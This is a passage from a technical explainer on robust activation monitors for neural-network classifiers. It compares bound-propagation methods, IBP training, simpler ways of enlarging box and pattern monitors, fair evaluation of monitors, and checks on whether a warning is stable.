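Cheng and colleagues also tested a remedy that leaves the monitor unchanged. They retrained the layers after the monitored one to assign a probability of 0.1 to each of the ten digits whenever a vector came from one of the sampled corners. The retrained network did so for all the sampled vectors, and its accuracy on test images barely changed (98.8% before, 98.84% after). Low confidence could then serve as a second warning when the monitor raises no alarm. With a robust box, the engineer would have to exclude from this retraining any corners that perturbations of training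 inputs can reach, such as the one near A, because the network might otherwise assign low confidence to slightly changed training images.

### Plain boxes already miss a lot

Robust monitors miss everything that the plain monitors they enlarge miss, which can be a lot. Wu and colleagues tested box monitors for a digit classifier on 10,000 images of digits and 10,000 images of clothing. The monitors on the last layer rarely gave false alarms but missed very many of the clothing images. They attribute the misses to boxes that are too coarse. Dividing the training vectors into more clusters often helped, and in most cases the number of correctly accepted digits fell only at the finest settings. For the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9, the number of clusters made no difference.

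Such a monitor would gain little from bound propagation, because it has few false alarms to remove and its boxes already contain too much empty space. The case for a robust monitor is stronger when a plain monitor catches most unusual inputs but gives many false alarms.

Yahiaoui and colleagues found that using more clusters improved detection on a network with ten classes but, on a network with a hundred classes, slightly worsened the detection of images that resembled the familiar ones. Each class in the second network had fewer training images, so the limits of a small cluster depended heavily on a few images.

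They also describe the region of inputs that a box accepts, which consists of separate flat-sided pieces, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons that fits the box. If n monitored neurons have intervals that contain zero, there can be up to 2ⁿ such combinations. Enlarging the box can make more intervals contain zero. In the running example, no interval of the plain box contains zero, but one interval of the symbolic box and both intervals of the IBP box do. The enlarged box may therefore accept inputs that the network processes quite differently from any training input.

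### The race-track results

The race-track experiment in Cheng's original four-page paper seems to be the only published measurement of how much detection power a robust monitor loses. The experiment included ordinary driving and staged situations absent from the training data, such as darkness, a construction site and ice on the track.

The best plain monitor gave false alarms on 0.62% of images and warned at a substantially higher rate in the staged situations. The robust version reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.125%. At ten images per second, this is one false alarm every 80 seconds on average instead of one every 16. Cheng writes that the detection rate stayed "roughly the same". A robust monitor can't detect more than its plain counterpart, so any difference on the same images must have been a loss, though apparently a small one.

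This is encouraging, because Cheng used IBP, the loosest of the common methods. In this case, even loose bounds removed most of the false alarms without an obvious loss of detection. But the paper, which calls the evaluation preliminary, leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge how far the result carries over:

- the perturbation radius and the perturbation layer
- the size and structure of the network, and which layer the monitor inspected
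- whether the monitor stored boxes, on-off patterns or codes with several bits
- the number of test images
- the detection rates before and after the change, both overall and for each staged situation

The number of images matters because the false-alarm rates are so low. Five false alarms in 800 images would be 0.625% and one would be 0.125%, so the published figures fit a test that small, but they fit 50 and 10 false alarms in 8,000 images equally well. With only 800 images, a single false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%, even if the images were independent, so the reduction could be much smaller than 80%.

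The choice of unusual situations probably also favoured the robust monitor. Darkness changes almost every pixel, and a construction site introduces large new objects. A monitor can lose much of its sensitivity and still detect changes of that size. Light fog or a partly dirty lens would be a harder test, because their activations are more likely to lie just outside the plain set, in the region the enlargement adds. The 2023 overview by Cheng and colleagues makes a related criticism of its own demonstration, which tests a digit classifier with clothing as the only unusual images.

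Cheng also reports that some monitors gave no false alarms but hardly ever warned. He doesn't say whether these were plain or robust monitors, or why they warned so rarely. Too many don't-care bits could cause this in a robust pattern monitor, and very loose bounds could cause it in a robust box monitor. Cheng planned further studies on training networks that are easier to monitor.

### No later tests of the method

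There appear to be no later published evaluations of monitors built with bound propagation. The 2023 overview, which Cheng co-wrote, cites the original paper only for its use of several bits per neuron and reports no new measurements of robust monitors. Later work on box monitors has mostly used other methods. Yahiaoui and colleagues build their boxes from training activations alone and count how many limits a new input's activations exceed. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) places boxes on small layers added to a language model to adapt it to a subject. It enlarges the boxes by an adjustable margin and trains the model to produce similar activations for a question and its paraphrases.

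Collecting suitable test images is probably harder than running the comparison. Cheng, Wu and colleagues suggest recording data from a fleet of vehicles for a long period, such as a year, while the system only assists a human driver. The recordings would include natural situations outside the domain planned for automated driving. Some boundaries would still be hard to test this way. If the domain were limited to Munich, for instance, a monitor probably couldn't tell images of Munich from images of other German cities.

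By the containment argument, the monitors can differ only on images where the plain monitor warns. With such recordings, the engineer can therefore compare the two monitors by running the robust one on only those images. If the robust monitor also warns on all of 300 independent unusual images that the plain monitor detected, the engineer can be 95% confident that it loses fewer than 1% of such detections.

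## Can tighter bounds or different training reduce the cost?

An engineer can narrow a robust monitor's bounds by calculating them more precisely, applying the perturbation at a later layer, or training the network differently. Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these methods on a robust monitor. Cheng used IBP in the race-track experiment and doesn't mention any special training. Verification research shows how much each method narrows the bounds, but the effect on a monitor's detection rate has to be inferred.

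Tighter bounds can recover only inputs like Q, which the monitor misses because its bounds are loose. The number of such inputs depends on how far the IBP bounds overshoot, and the overshoot grows quickly with depth.

### Why IBP bounds get worse with depth

The formulas given earlier for two linear layers extend to a network of L layers without ReLU:

- true radius = |W_L … W₂W₁|Δ
- IBP radius = |W_L| … |W₂||W₁|Δ

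IBP takes absolute values at every layer, so each added layer can increase the error. In the running example, two layers make the IBP interval near A twice as wide as the true interval. If the same two layers appeared three times in a row without ReLU, the true radius would be 8Δ and the IBP radius 64Δ.

Real layers are much wider, which makes the problem worse. Before training, the weights are random and so are their signs. With n hidden neurons between two layers, n paths lead from each input to each output. The weight products along these paths partly cancel, so their sum typically grows only with √n, while IBP adds their absolute values, which gives a sum that grows with n. Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the true radius to the IBP radius the tightness. For two random linear layers, it is about √(π/(2n)). With 500 hidden neurons, that is 0.056, so the IBP interval is about 18 times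 too wide. With a ReLU between the layers, it is about 13 times too wide.

Depth loosens IBP bounds more than width does. Mao and colleagues prove that the tightness of a random linear network with L layers is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. For six layers of 500 neurons, the IBP interval is on average more than 5,000 times too wide.

Most kinds of training barely tighten the IBP bounds. Mao and colleagues also measured a small four-layer network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They had trained it on deliberately altered images, a common way to make networks harder to fool. When the training changed each pixel by at most 2/255 (two pixel steps), the network's tightness was 0.001, so the IBP intervals were about 1,000 times too wide. This figure is for the network's output and very small neighbourhoods. The bounds should be a little tighter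 at a monitored layer slightly before the output.

It is therefore surprising that Cheng's IBP monitor kept nearly all its detections. A very small Δ, a shallow network or a perturbation applied at a late layer could explain this.

### What tighter bounds gain, and what they cost

Symbolic bounds avoid this error, and their remaining error comes from undecided neurons. Mao and colleagues cite a figure of about 1% of neurons being undecided for the networks and radii that verification researchers usually study. If the network on a vehicle were similar, symbolic bounds could be far narrower than IBP bounds, and most losses like Q would disappear. But researchers often study networks trained for robustness, and an ordinary network with a large Δ probably has more undecided neurons.

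Computing symbolic bounds takes days or weeks on one processor core, as described earlier, though graphics processors can shorten this. An engineer who has that time should probably try symbolic bounds first, since they change neither the network nor the guarantee.

Branch-and-bound tightens the bounds further by splitting undecided neurons into their two cases. Results from the 2026 verification competition give a rough idea of the difference. Ladner and colleagues included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, that computes CROWN bounds, adjusts the slopes of the lines and then stops. It proved 544 statements in the main part of the competition, while α,β-CROWN, which adds branch-and-bound, proved 1,982.

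These numbers exaggerate the benefit of splitting. SuperSimple has results for fewer benchmarks, and for three image benchmarks the proposers had removed most cases that plain symbolic bounds could prove. The benchmarks also posed yes-or-no questions about a network's output, where a slightly better bound can turn a failed proof into a successful one while hardly changing the size of a monitor's box.

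Using branch-and-bound for every limit of every training input is impractical. The competition allowed 100 seconds per question on several of its image benchmarks. A layer of 84 neurons has 168 limits, so 50,000 training images would take about 27 years at that rate on one machine.

For a box monitor, though, nearly all of this work is unnecessary. The finished box has only 168 sides, and a single training input determines each one. For each side, a program can proceed as follows:

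1. Find the training input whose cheap bound reaches furthest out.
2. Tighten that one bound with branch-and-bound.
3. If it still reaches furthest, stop. Otherwise, repeat with the input that now reaches furthest.

The box is then the same as if the program had tightened every bound this way. If each side took ten attempts of 100 seconds, the whole box would take about two days. Each side could take many more attempts if many inputs have similarly loose bounds.

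This shortcut doesn't work for pattern monitors, because each training input contributes its own word. With 20 don't-care bits per word, 50,000 images would require a million checks of whether a neuron can really switch, which would take about three years at 100 seconds each. A quick search can settle some of these checks by finding a small change to the image that flips the neuron, which means the bit has to stay a don't-care.

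Long time limits are probably not worthwhile in either case. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) ran α,β-CROWN on networks trained to be easy to verify. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced the total time for one group of networks from 1,311 to 208 hours without changing the ranking of the best networks. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of 60,000 questions about six such networks were still open even after 1,000 seconds each.

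More elaborate tools also have more room for bugs, and a single unsound bound voids Lemma 1 for that training input. The competition counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Some of these were counted because a counterexample was missing, which wouldn't affect a monitor. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months, mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, came second and had no such answers.

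### Perturbing a later layer

If the perturbation starts at a hidden layer, the bounds pass through fewer layers where they can loosen. When k_p = k − 1, only one layer remains and the IBP interval for each neuron is exact.

In the running example, the hidden values are (0.8, 0.4) for A and (1, 0) for B. Changing each hidden value by up to 0.1 moves each monitored value by up to 0.2. IBP then gives the box [0.1, 1.1] × [−0.1, 0.5], the same box as the symbolic method, without any symbolic calculation.

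However, this calculation proves less about the inputs, because allowing 0.1 at the hidden layer covers only input changes of up to 0.05, as shown earlier. (The box also covers changes of 0.1, but only the symbolic calculation shows that.) To cover input changes of 0.1 this way, the engineer would have to allow 0.2 at the hidden layer. The box would then grow to [−0.1, 1.3] × [−0.3, 0.7], larger than the one from running IBP on the input. Near B, for instance, it allows for changes in h₂, although no input change of 0.1 can switch that neuron on.

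So a later perturbation layer isn't an easy way to get the same guarantee. It makes more sense if the engineer wants a guarantee about features. A change in lighting may alter thousands of pixels by more than any reasonable Δ and still move the values in a late layer only slightly. The engineer could photograph the same scenes in different light, record how much the hidden values change, and choose Δ accordingly. But nobody could check such a guarantee by comparing two images, which is still a drawback.

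When k_p = k − 1 and the monitored layer has no ReLU, the radius |W|Δ is the same for every training input, so the robust box is the plain box with a fixed margin on each side, 0.2 in the example. Bound propagation contributes only the size of each neuron's margin, which an engineer can calculate from the weights without processing the training images again.

### Training the network with IBP

IBP training includes the bounds in the training objective. For each training image, it computes bounds on the class scores and takes the worst case, with the lowest score for the correct class and the highest for all others. It then adjusts the weights to make the correct class score highest even in that case. The radius usually starts at zero and grows during training, because the early bounds would otherwise be too wide to learn from.

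The training goal favours weights whose paths don't cancel. Mao and colleagues prove, under some conditions, that IBP training increases the tightness of IBP bounds on linear networks, and they measured the same effect in ReLU networks. The table shows their results for the four-layer CIFAR-10 network. SABR, a newer method, passes only a small part of each neighbourhood through the network. The "excess" columns show how many times too wide the IBP intervals were.

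| Training method | Accuracy, radius 2/255 | Excess | Accuracy, radius 8/255 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images, no bounds | 81.2% | about 1,000 | 69.3% | about 140 |
| SABR | 75.6% | 5.5 | 48.2% | 1.05 |
| IBP | 63.0% | 1.2 | 42.2% | 1.02 |

After IBP training, the bounds that take the least compute are almost exact, but the network mislabels many more images. Mao and colleagues attribute this loss of accuracy to how strongly exact IBP bounds restrict the weights. For example, if two linear layers together turn 100 inputs into 100 outputs, their combined matrix has 10,000 entries. If IBP is exact and no weight is zero, only 199 of those entries can have freely chosen signs.

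Better tuning recovers part of the lost accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues searched systematically for good training settings on a larger, seven-layer network. On CIFAR-10, the most accurate networks they list reached 71.4% at a radius of 2/255 and 52.6% at 8/255 with plain IBP training, and 82.0% and 56.1% with SABR. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, IBP reached 34.2% and SABR 42.1% at a radius of 1/255, while *CTBENCH* (2024) reports 48.0% for ordinary training. Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings on the test images, as is common in this field, and found that this inflates the results.

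IBP training loses little accuracy on handwritten digits. At a radius of 0.1, *CTBENCH* reports 98.87% accuracy with IBP training and 99.47% with training on altered images. A verifier could prove the labels of 98.26% of the test images for the IBP network. For the other network, it could not prove the label of any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. Digits are therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy IBP training would lose on a vehicle.

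The newer methods keep more accuracy partly because they rely less on IBP bounds, and their bounds are looser as a result. At 2/255, the SABR network in the table is 12.6 points more accurate than the IBP network, but its IBP intervals are still 5.5 times too wide. A SABR network with symbolic bounds for the monitor might be a sensible combination. Even then, the engineer would give up some accuracy in the network that steers the vehicle for the sake of the monitor, which will often be a bad trade.

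A network's depth and width also affect how much IBP can prove. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP and measured the share of training images whose labels IBP could prove. The share peaked at seven layers and then fell. When they widened a seven-layer network, up to 16 times the usual width, the share kept rising, but by less and less. A network meant for IBP training should therefore be wide rather than very deep.

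### Does insensitivity hide unusual inputs?

A monitor can detect an unusual input only if what is unusual about it affects the activations. Training that makes activations less sensitive to the input could therefore narrow the bounds but also weaken the monitor.

Researchers who measure a network's uncertainty know this problem as feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes how a network can map unusual inputs to the same region of a late layer as familiar ones, as happens with R. To prevent this, some methods limit the network's response from both sides. If h(x) stands for the activations and d for the distance between two inputs, they aim for

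L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ distance between h(x) and h(x′) ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

The upper limit keeps small input changes from having large effects. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains that the lower limit keeps the network from merging meaningfully different inputs. IBP training lowers only the upper limit. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) argues that a smaller upper limit concentrates the features more strongly around their mean and so increases collapse.

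A neuron that responds little to small input changes can still respond strongly to large ones. Suppose a neuron computes the average brightness of an image. If every pixel can change by at most 0.1, the neuron also changes by at most 0.1, and its IBP bounds are exact. If darkness lowers every pixel by 0.5, the neuron drops by 0.5, well outside those bounds. However, a neuron that ignores brightness has even narrower bounds. If brightness doesn't help the network choose a label, nothing in IBP training favours the neuron that measures it over the one that ignores it.

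Halving all activations has no effect on the monitor, because the bounds shrink along with them. The monitor depends on how wide the bounds are compared with the distance between familiar and unusual activations, and the tightness figures don't measure this.

The experiments point in both directions, and none of them used IBP training with a box or pattern monitor:

- *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network with a penalty that makes it more robust. The network's output scores then separated familiar images significantly better from photographs of other objects and from house numbers.
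- *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that, in a CIFAR-10 network trained on altered images, a small deliberate change shifted the confidence scores of unusual inputs more than those of familiar ones. Its detector uses this difference by changing each new input itself, which an activation monitor doesn't do.
- *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that limiting the response from both sides did reduce feature collapse. This improved detection on simple tasks but made no significant difference on harder ones, perhaps because features that don't help with the label can add misleading correlations.
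- *HALO* (2025) argues from a small two-dimensional example that training a classifier to resist attacks isn't enough to make its detection of unusual inputs resist them too. The training also has to include attacked examples of unusual inputs.

The effect probably depends on the detector as well as the training. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 detection methods on 56 versions of the same image network, each trained differently. Detection improved as the networks became more accurate, then declined when advanced training methods raised accuracy above the baseline. No detection method was best for every network. A result for confidence scores may therefore not hold for boxes, and the loss of accuracy from IBP training could itself affect detection.

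Cheng planned training studies aimed at "better monitorability", a term he doesn't define. One approach would be to penalize wide bounds at the monitored layer during training. Their width would need to be measured relative to how much the activations vary across the training set, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking all its activations. The network could still drop features that only matter for unusual inputs, so the training would probably need some examples of such inputs too. The closest tested method is LoRA-BAM, the language-model monitor whose training on paraphrases has a similar aim, but it doesn't use bound propagation.

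## Do simpler ways of enlarging the monitor work as well?

An engineer can enlarge a monitor without bound propagation by accepting patterns that nearly match a stored one, widening the boxes, recording more inputs, or ignoring a few neurons that leave their range. Most of these methods take much less computation than bound propagation. Some can also give the guarantee of Lemma 1 if the enlargement is big enough, and they then differ from a robust monitor only in how many unusual inputs they miss.

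### Accepting patterns that differ in a few bits

The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of bits in which they differ. The original pattern monitor by Cheng and colleagues stores every pattern within a distance γ of a recorded one. For γ = 1, the program takes each bit of a recorded pattern in turn and lets it be either 0 or 1, so 001 contributes –01, 0–1 and 00–, where the dash stands for either value. It repeats this step for larger distances. A lookup still takes at most one step per neuron.

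To choose γ, the engineer runs the monitor on validation images and raises γ until a warning often coincides with a wrong label. The table shows the results for the handwritten-digit and stop-sign monitors. The last column is calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent with 10,000 images for the digits and 240 for the stop sign.

| Monitor | γ | Images with a warning | Misclassified share of warnings | Errors caught |
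|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 82 of 119 (69%) |
| | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 44 of 119 (37%) |
| | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 19 of 119 (16%) |
| Stop sign | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 8 |
| | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | 7 |
| | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 7 |
| | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 6 |

For digits at γ = 0, the monitor warned on 7.66% of images, and 10.70% of those were misclassified, which is 0.82% of all images. The network misclassified 1.19% of all images, so the monitor caught 69% of the errors. As γ grew, a larger share of the warnings were for misclassified images, but the monitor missed most of the errors.

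Raising γ from 0 to 1 gave a much better trade-off than raising it from 1 to 2. The first increase removed 527 warnings on correctly classified digits, but the monitor stopped catching 38 errors, a ratio of about 14 to one. The second removed 116 such warnings and lost another 25 errors, a ratio of less than five to one. The stop-sign monitor did better still. At γ = 3 it had lost only two of the eight errors it originally caught, while warnings on correctly classified images had fallen from 71 to 5. With so few errors, this could be luck. The network's error rate of 3.27% covers all 43 kinds of sign, so we can't use it to work out what share of the stop-sign errors the monitor caught.

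All of these images came from the intended conditions, so the table doesn't show how often the monitors detect unusual inputs. A monitor that catches fewer wrong labels may still detect an unusual input such as a construction site.

When this monitor raises a warning, the input's pattern is guaranteed to differ in more than γ bits from the pattern of every correctly classified training image of the predicted class. The input itself may still be very close to one of those images, because a tiny change to an image can flip more than γ neurons.

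Bound propagation can close this gap. If all training inputs share one stored set and no training word has more than m don't-care bits, no small perturbation can flip more than m bits, so γ = m gives the guarantee of Lemma 1. But this accepts far more patterns than necessary. With 40 neurons and m = 5, a robust monitor adds at most 32 patterns per training input, while the Hamming monitor adds about 760,000. The robust monitor allows flips only in the bits that might change near that input, whereas the Hamming monitor allows any five bits to flip, including those of neurons far from their threshold.

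The running example shows the same effect. With symbolic bounds, the robust monitor stores 10 and 11. A Hamming monitor with γ = 1 also covers both neighbourhoods, but it adds 01 and so misses Q = (0.60, 0.03), which the robust monitor detects.

### Widening the boxes

Henzinger and colleagues widen a box by stretching every interval around its centre by the same percentage. For each vector outside the boxes, they calculate how much a box would have to grow to contain it. The engineer can then pick the smallest percentage that achieves a desired false-alarm rate.

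For a digit network trained on five of the ten digits, widening the boxes by 9% was enough to remove all false alarms. That value was chosen from the results on the test images, so new images could still cause some. For traffic signs, where there was too little data for the boxes to stabilize, all boxes were widened by 10% and the clusters were also made coarser. The paper doesn't report the effect of the widening alone.

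The other common choice is to add a fixed buffer δ to each side of every interval, like the adjustable margin in the 2023 overview by Cheng and colleagues, who don't connect its size to any change in the input.

### When does a buffer give the same guarantee?

Suppose Kⱼ bounds how fast neuron j can change, meaning that the neuron's value changes by at most Kⱼ·Δ whenever no input coordinate changes by more than Δ.

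1. Let w be an input within Δ of a training input v.
2. The value of neuron j for v lies between Lⱼ and Uⱼ, because the plain box contains every training vector.
3. The value for w therefore lies between Lⱼ − KⱼΔ and Uⱼ + KⱼΔ.
4. If δ is at least KⱼΔ for every monitored neuron, the monitor is silent on w.

A single buffer for all neurons has to be large enough for the neuron whose value changes fastest with the input. The engineer can avoid this by giving each neuron its own buffer, KⱼΔ. A smaller buffer may also work, for example if the neuron barely responds to changes near the training inputs that set the box's limits, but the engineer would need other evidence to prove it.

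The easiest way to find Kⱼ is to take the absolute value of every weight, multiply the resulting matrices, |W_k| … |W₁|, and add up row j of the product. This is valid for ReLU networks because ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs. The calculation runs once per network, and a new Δ then requires only a multiplication, whereas a robust monitor needs new bounds for every training input.

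However, the resulting buffer can be far too wide. It equals the IBP radius for a network without ReLU, which was more than 5,000 times too wide on average for six random layers of 500 neurons. IBP on individual inputs never gives wider bounds than this buffer, because it uses the same weights but also accounts for which neurons stay switched off near each input.

In the running example, the weights give K = 4 for both monitored neurons, so Δ = 0.1 requires a buffer of 0.4. The true maximum is K = 2, because z₁, for instance, is 2x₂ − 0.1 when x₁ is larger than x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 0.1 otherwise. A buffer of 0.2 is therefore enough and produces the same box as symbolic bound propagation. In a large network, however, finding the true maximum is itself a hard verification problem.

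Widening every interval by the same percentage can also give the guarantee, but it tends to put the extra room in the wrong place, because the margin depends on how much a neuron varied in training, not on how strongly it responds to small changes. A neuron with the same value for every training input gets no margin at all. In the example, the plain intervals are 0.6 and 0.2 wide, and both need a margin of 0.2 on each side. The second interval has to triple in width, and the same percentage triples the first, which gives it a margin of 0.6 on each side. Widening this box by 9% would extend the guarantee only to Δ = 0.0045, about one brightness step of an ordinary image.

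The table compares monitors that each use a single box and are guaranteed not to raise an alarm for any input within 0.1 of A or B. As before, the detection rate assumes that unusual inputs are spread evenly over the rest of the input square.

| Enlargement | Box | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer of 0.2, from the true maximum | [0.1, 1.1] × [−0.1, 0.5] | 75.0% |
| Robust box, symbolic bounds | [0.1, 1.1] × [−0.1, 0.5] | 75.0% |
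| Robust box, IBP | [−0.1, 1.1] × [−0.1, 0.7] | 65.2% |
| Intervals three times as wide | [−0.3, 1.5] × [−0.1, 0.5] | 63.6% |
| Buffer of 0.4, from the weights | [−0.1, 1.3] × [−0.3, 0.7] | 44.6% |

### What do bounds for each input add?

A single robust box is a plain box with a separate margin on each side. Bound propagation is one way to choose these margins, and the finished monitor keeps no record of the individual training inputs. If all neurons respond about equally strongly everywhere, a well-chosen buffer will work just as well.

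Bounds for each input matter more when the monitor has several boxes or stores patterns, because the enlargement can then differ between training inputs. Suppose the engineer monitors the example's hidden layer and gives A and B a box each. The neuron h₂ is switched off throughout B's neighbourhood, so B's robust box allows only h₂ = 0. Near A, h₂ is active and can change by 0.2. A fixed buffer large enough to cover this change must also allow 0.2 in B's box.

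The input (0.6, 0.5), which is 0.3 away from both A and B in one coordinate, produces the hidden values (1.1, 0.1). B's buffered box accepts this vector because 0.1 is within the buffer. The robust monitor gives the same guarantee but detects this input, because both of its boxes reject the vector.

How often this happens in a real network depends on how much the neurons' sensitivity varies across inputs. An engineer could estimate this variation by computing bounds for a few hundred training inputs and comparing their widths. If the widths hardly vary, there is little reason to process the other 50,000 inputs.

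### Adding more recordings or random copies

The engineer can add the activations of more inputs to the stored set instead of calculating margins. The monitor is then guaranteed to be silent on those exact inputs as well, but not on any others.

Henzinger and colleagues added the test images of the known classes to the monitor's boxes. They then ran the monitor on the same images, so the false alarms were bound to disappear. The monitor often still detected almost as many images of unknown classes as before. Adding ordinary images therefore seems to reduce detection only slightly, though this experiment doesn't measure how many false alarms it would prevent on new images.

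They also prove that if the boxes had converged, meaning that no further input of a known class could enlarge them, the monitor would accept every correctly classified input. But no one can prove convergence from a finite collection of images, and on the race track, Cheng found that adding validation images was not enough.

Adding randomly changed copies of the training images also enlarges the monitor and takes little computation. The engineer chooses how strong the changes are and how many copies to make. As explained earlier, random changes almost never come close to the worst case in high dimensions, so they can't be used to prove Lemma 1, but they do give a useful statistical guarantee. Suppose a single box covers 40 neurons and the engineer adds one random copy of each of 50,000 training images. By the same reasoning as for plain boxes, a fresh random copy of a randomly chosen training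 image then triggers a warning with an average probability of at most 80/50,000, or 0.16%.

If the real disturbance is sensor noise and the copies imitate it well, they may be all the engineer needs. The copies can also imitate changes that a neighbourhood describes poorly, such as an entire image becoming brighter. If all copies stay within Δ of their originals, the sampled box lies inside every robust box for that Δ, so it detects every unusual input that any of those robust boxes detects.

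Sampling is also a good check on bound propagation. For each side of the box, the true limit lies between the most extreme sampled value and the calculated bound. If the two are close, tighter bounds aren't worth the effort.

### Tolerating a few neurons out of range

A monitor can also leave the ranges unchanged and warn only if more than a certain number of neurons fall outside them. In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues store each neuron's mean and standard deviation for each class. Their monitor warns if too few neurons have values within two standard deviations of their means.

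Such a monitor has to tolerate some outliers. If the values follow a bell curve, about 5% lie outside this range even for ordinary inputs. With 40 independent neurons, all 40 would be in range for only about 13% of ordinary inputs. The method also lacks a plain monitor's guarantee, because even a training input can have too many neurons out of range.

If the ranges run from the smallest to the largest training value instead, the monitor keeps the plain guarantee. It also satisfies Lemma 1 if no small perturbation of a training input can push more than the tolerated number of neurons out of range. Bound propagation could check this condition. In the running example, tolerating one out-of-range neuron isn't enough, because the input (0.65, 0.15) is within 0.05 of A but both of its activations are outside the plain box.

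A monitor that tolerates a few out-of-range neurons doesn't limit how far out of range they can be. For example, the input (0.9, 0.4) produces (0.7, 0.9). The second value is three times the largest that neuron produced in training, but a monitor that tolerates one neuron accepts the input. A robust box lets every neuron move, but only a little.

Yahiaoui and colleagues compared counting the neurons outside a box with adding up how far outside they are. Across 12 combinations of network and type of unusual image, the two scores differed by at most 1.2 points on a scale from 50 (chance) to 100 (perfect). The unlimited movement may therefore matter less in practice than the example suggests. But this scale averages over all possible warning thresholds, including ones that give far too many false alarms for a vehicle. The summed distance is also easier to connect to Lemma 1, because a threshold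 of at least Δ times the sum of all Kⱼ gives the guarantee.

Hashemi and colleagues suggest choosing the tolerated number with substitutes such as noisy images, because real unusual inputs are often unavailable. Noisy images are a bad choice for an engineer who wants fewer false alarms, since the monitor would be tuned to warn about the changes it should ignore.

### What would a fair comparison hold equal?

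A comparison is only fair if all monitors use the same network, layer, training inputs and grouping into classes or clusters. The engineer should then adjust each method to give the same false-alarm rate on one set of ordinary recordings, confirm that rate on a second set, and compare detection rates on the same unusual inputs. Without this adjustment, the monitor with the larger stored set does better on false alarms and worse on detection.

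*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) shows that comparing monitors at unequal settings can be misleading. Its tool tunes and compares 19 kinds of monitor. In one test on a digit-recognition network, it tuned each monitor to detect photographs of objects while accepting at least 70% of ordinary digits. The Gaussian monitor detected 99% of the photographs and the box monitor detected none. But the Gaussian monitor accepted only 71% of the ordinary digits, compared with 91% for the box monitor, so these figures don't show which design is better.

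The earlier study by Hashemi and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison. They roughly matched their monitor's false-alarm rate to that of Henzinger and colleagues' boxes and found detection rates that were mostly similar or better. However, they define the false-alarm rate as the share of all warnings that are false. If two monitors have the same rate by this definition, the one that detects more unusual inputs must also give more false alarms. The rate also depends on how common unusual inputs are. If a monitor warns on 1% of ordinary inputs and 80% of unusual ones, about 1% of its warnings are false when half the inputs are unusual, but 93% are false when only one in a thousand is.

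(Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, later combined the two designs instead of choosing between them.)

Whoever designs the test must also decide which inputs count as unusual. *Monitizer* treats noisy digits as inputs that should cause a warning, while a robust monitor is meant to ignore small amounts of noise. In the test above, the box monitor warned on 9.3% of the noisy digits and 9.1% of the ordinary ones. This is a failure by *Monitizer*'s standard, but it is what an engineer would want from a monitor meant to ignore noise.

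A second fair comparison would hold the guarantee equal instead of the false-alarm rate. Every method would have to cover the same Δ, as in the table of boxes above, and the engineer would compare their detection rates. This suits someone who needs Lemma 1 for a safety argument. The first comparison is more relevant to someone who only wants fewer false alarms, and a simple buffer without any guarantee could win it.

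Nobody seems to have published a comparison between robust monitors and plain monitors enlarged in simpler ways. *Monitizer* includes box and Gaussian monitors but no Hamming monitor and none built with bound propagation. Cheng's race-track figures compare the robust monitor only with a plain one that wasn't enlarged, so a simpler change, such as making the boxes 9% wider or letting patterns differ in two bits, might have removed just as many false alarms.

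## Can warnings be made stable as well?

A robust monitor gives no warning on inputs close to its training inputs, but a tiny change to an image that triggers a warning can still stop the monitor from warning. Cheng uses bound propagation only to build the monitor, not while it runs.

Computing bounds for each new input can fill this gap. The check below follows directly from the definition of sound bounds, although nobody seems to have published it for activation monitors.

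### A check for a single input

Let r be the largest change per coordinate that the monitor's verdict should withstand. It can differ from Δ, the radius used to build the monitor. When a new input arrives, the program computes bounds on the activations of all inputs within r of it and compares them with the stored set:

- If the bounds lie entirely inside the stored set, no change of up to r can cause a warning. The silence is stable.
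- If the bounds and the stored set have no vector in common, no change of up to r can silence the monitor. The warning is stable.
- Otherwise, the result is undecided.

A box monitor's warning is provably stable if at least one neuron's whole interval lies outside the box's interval for that neuron. Proving that the absence of a warning is stable requires every neuron's interval to lie inside the box's.

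The table applies the check with r = 0.1 to the running example's symbolic box, [0.1, 1.1] × [−0.1, 0.5].

| Input | Monitor | Bounds on z₁ | Bounds on z₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | warns | [0.1, 0.5] | [0.7, 1.1] | stable warning |
| (0.60, 0.03) | warns | [−0.24, 0.16] | [0.1, 0.5] | undecided |
| (0.65, 0.15) | silent | [0, 0.4] | [0.2, 0.6] | undecided |
| (0, 1) | silent | [0.7, 1.1] | [−0.1, 0.3] | stable silence |

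For (0.9, 0.2), the warning is stable because z₂ is at least 0.7 throughout the neighbourhood and the box ends at 0.5. For (0.60, 0.03), the bounds overlap the box, so either the verdict can change within the neighbourhood or the bounds are too loose. Here the verdict can change, because (0.60, 0.11) is only 0.08 away and produces (0.12, 0.30), which the monitor accepts. In a large network, searching for such an input could settle some undecided cases, but failing to find one would not prove that the warning is stable.

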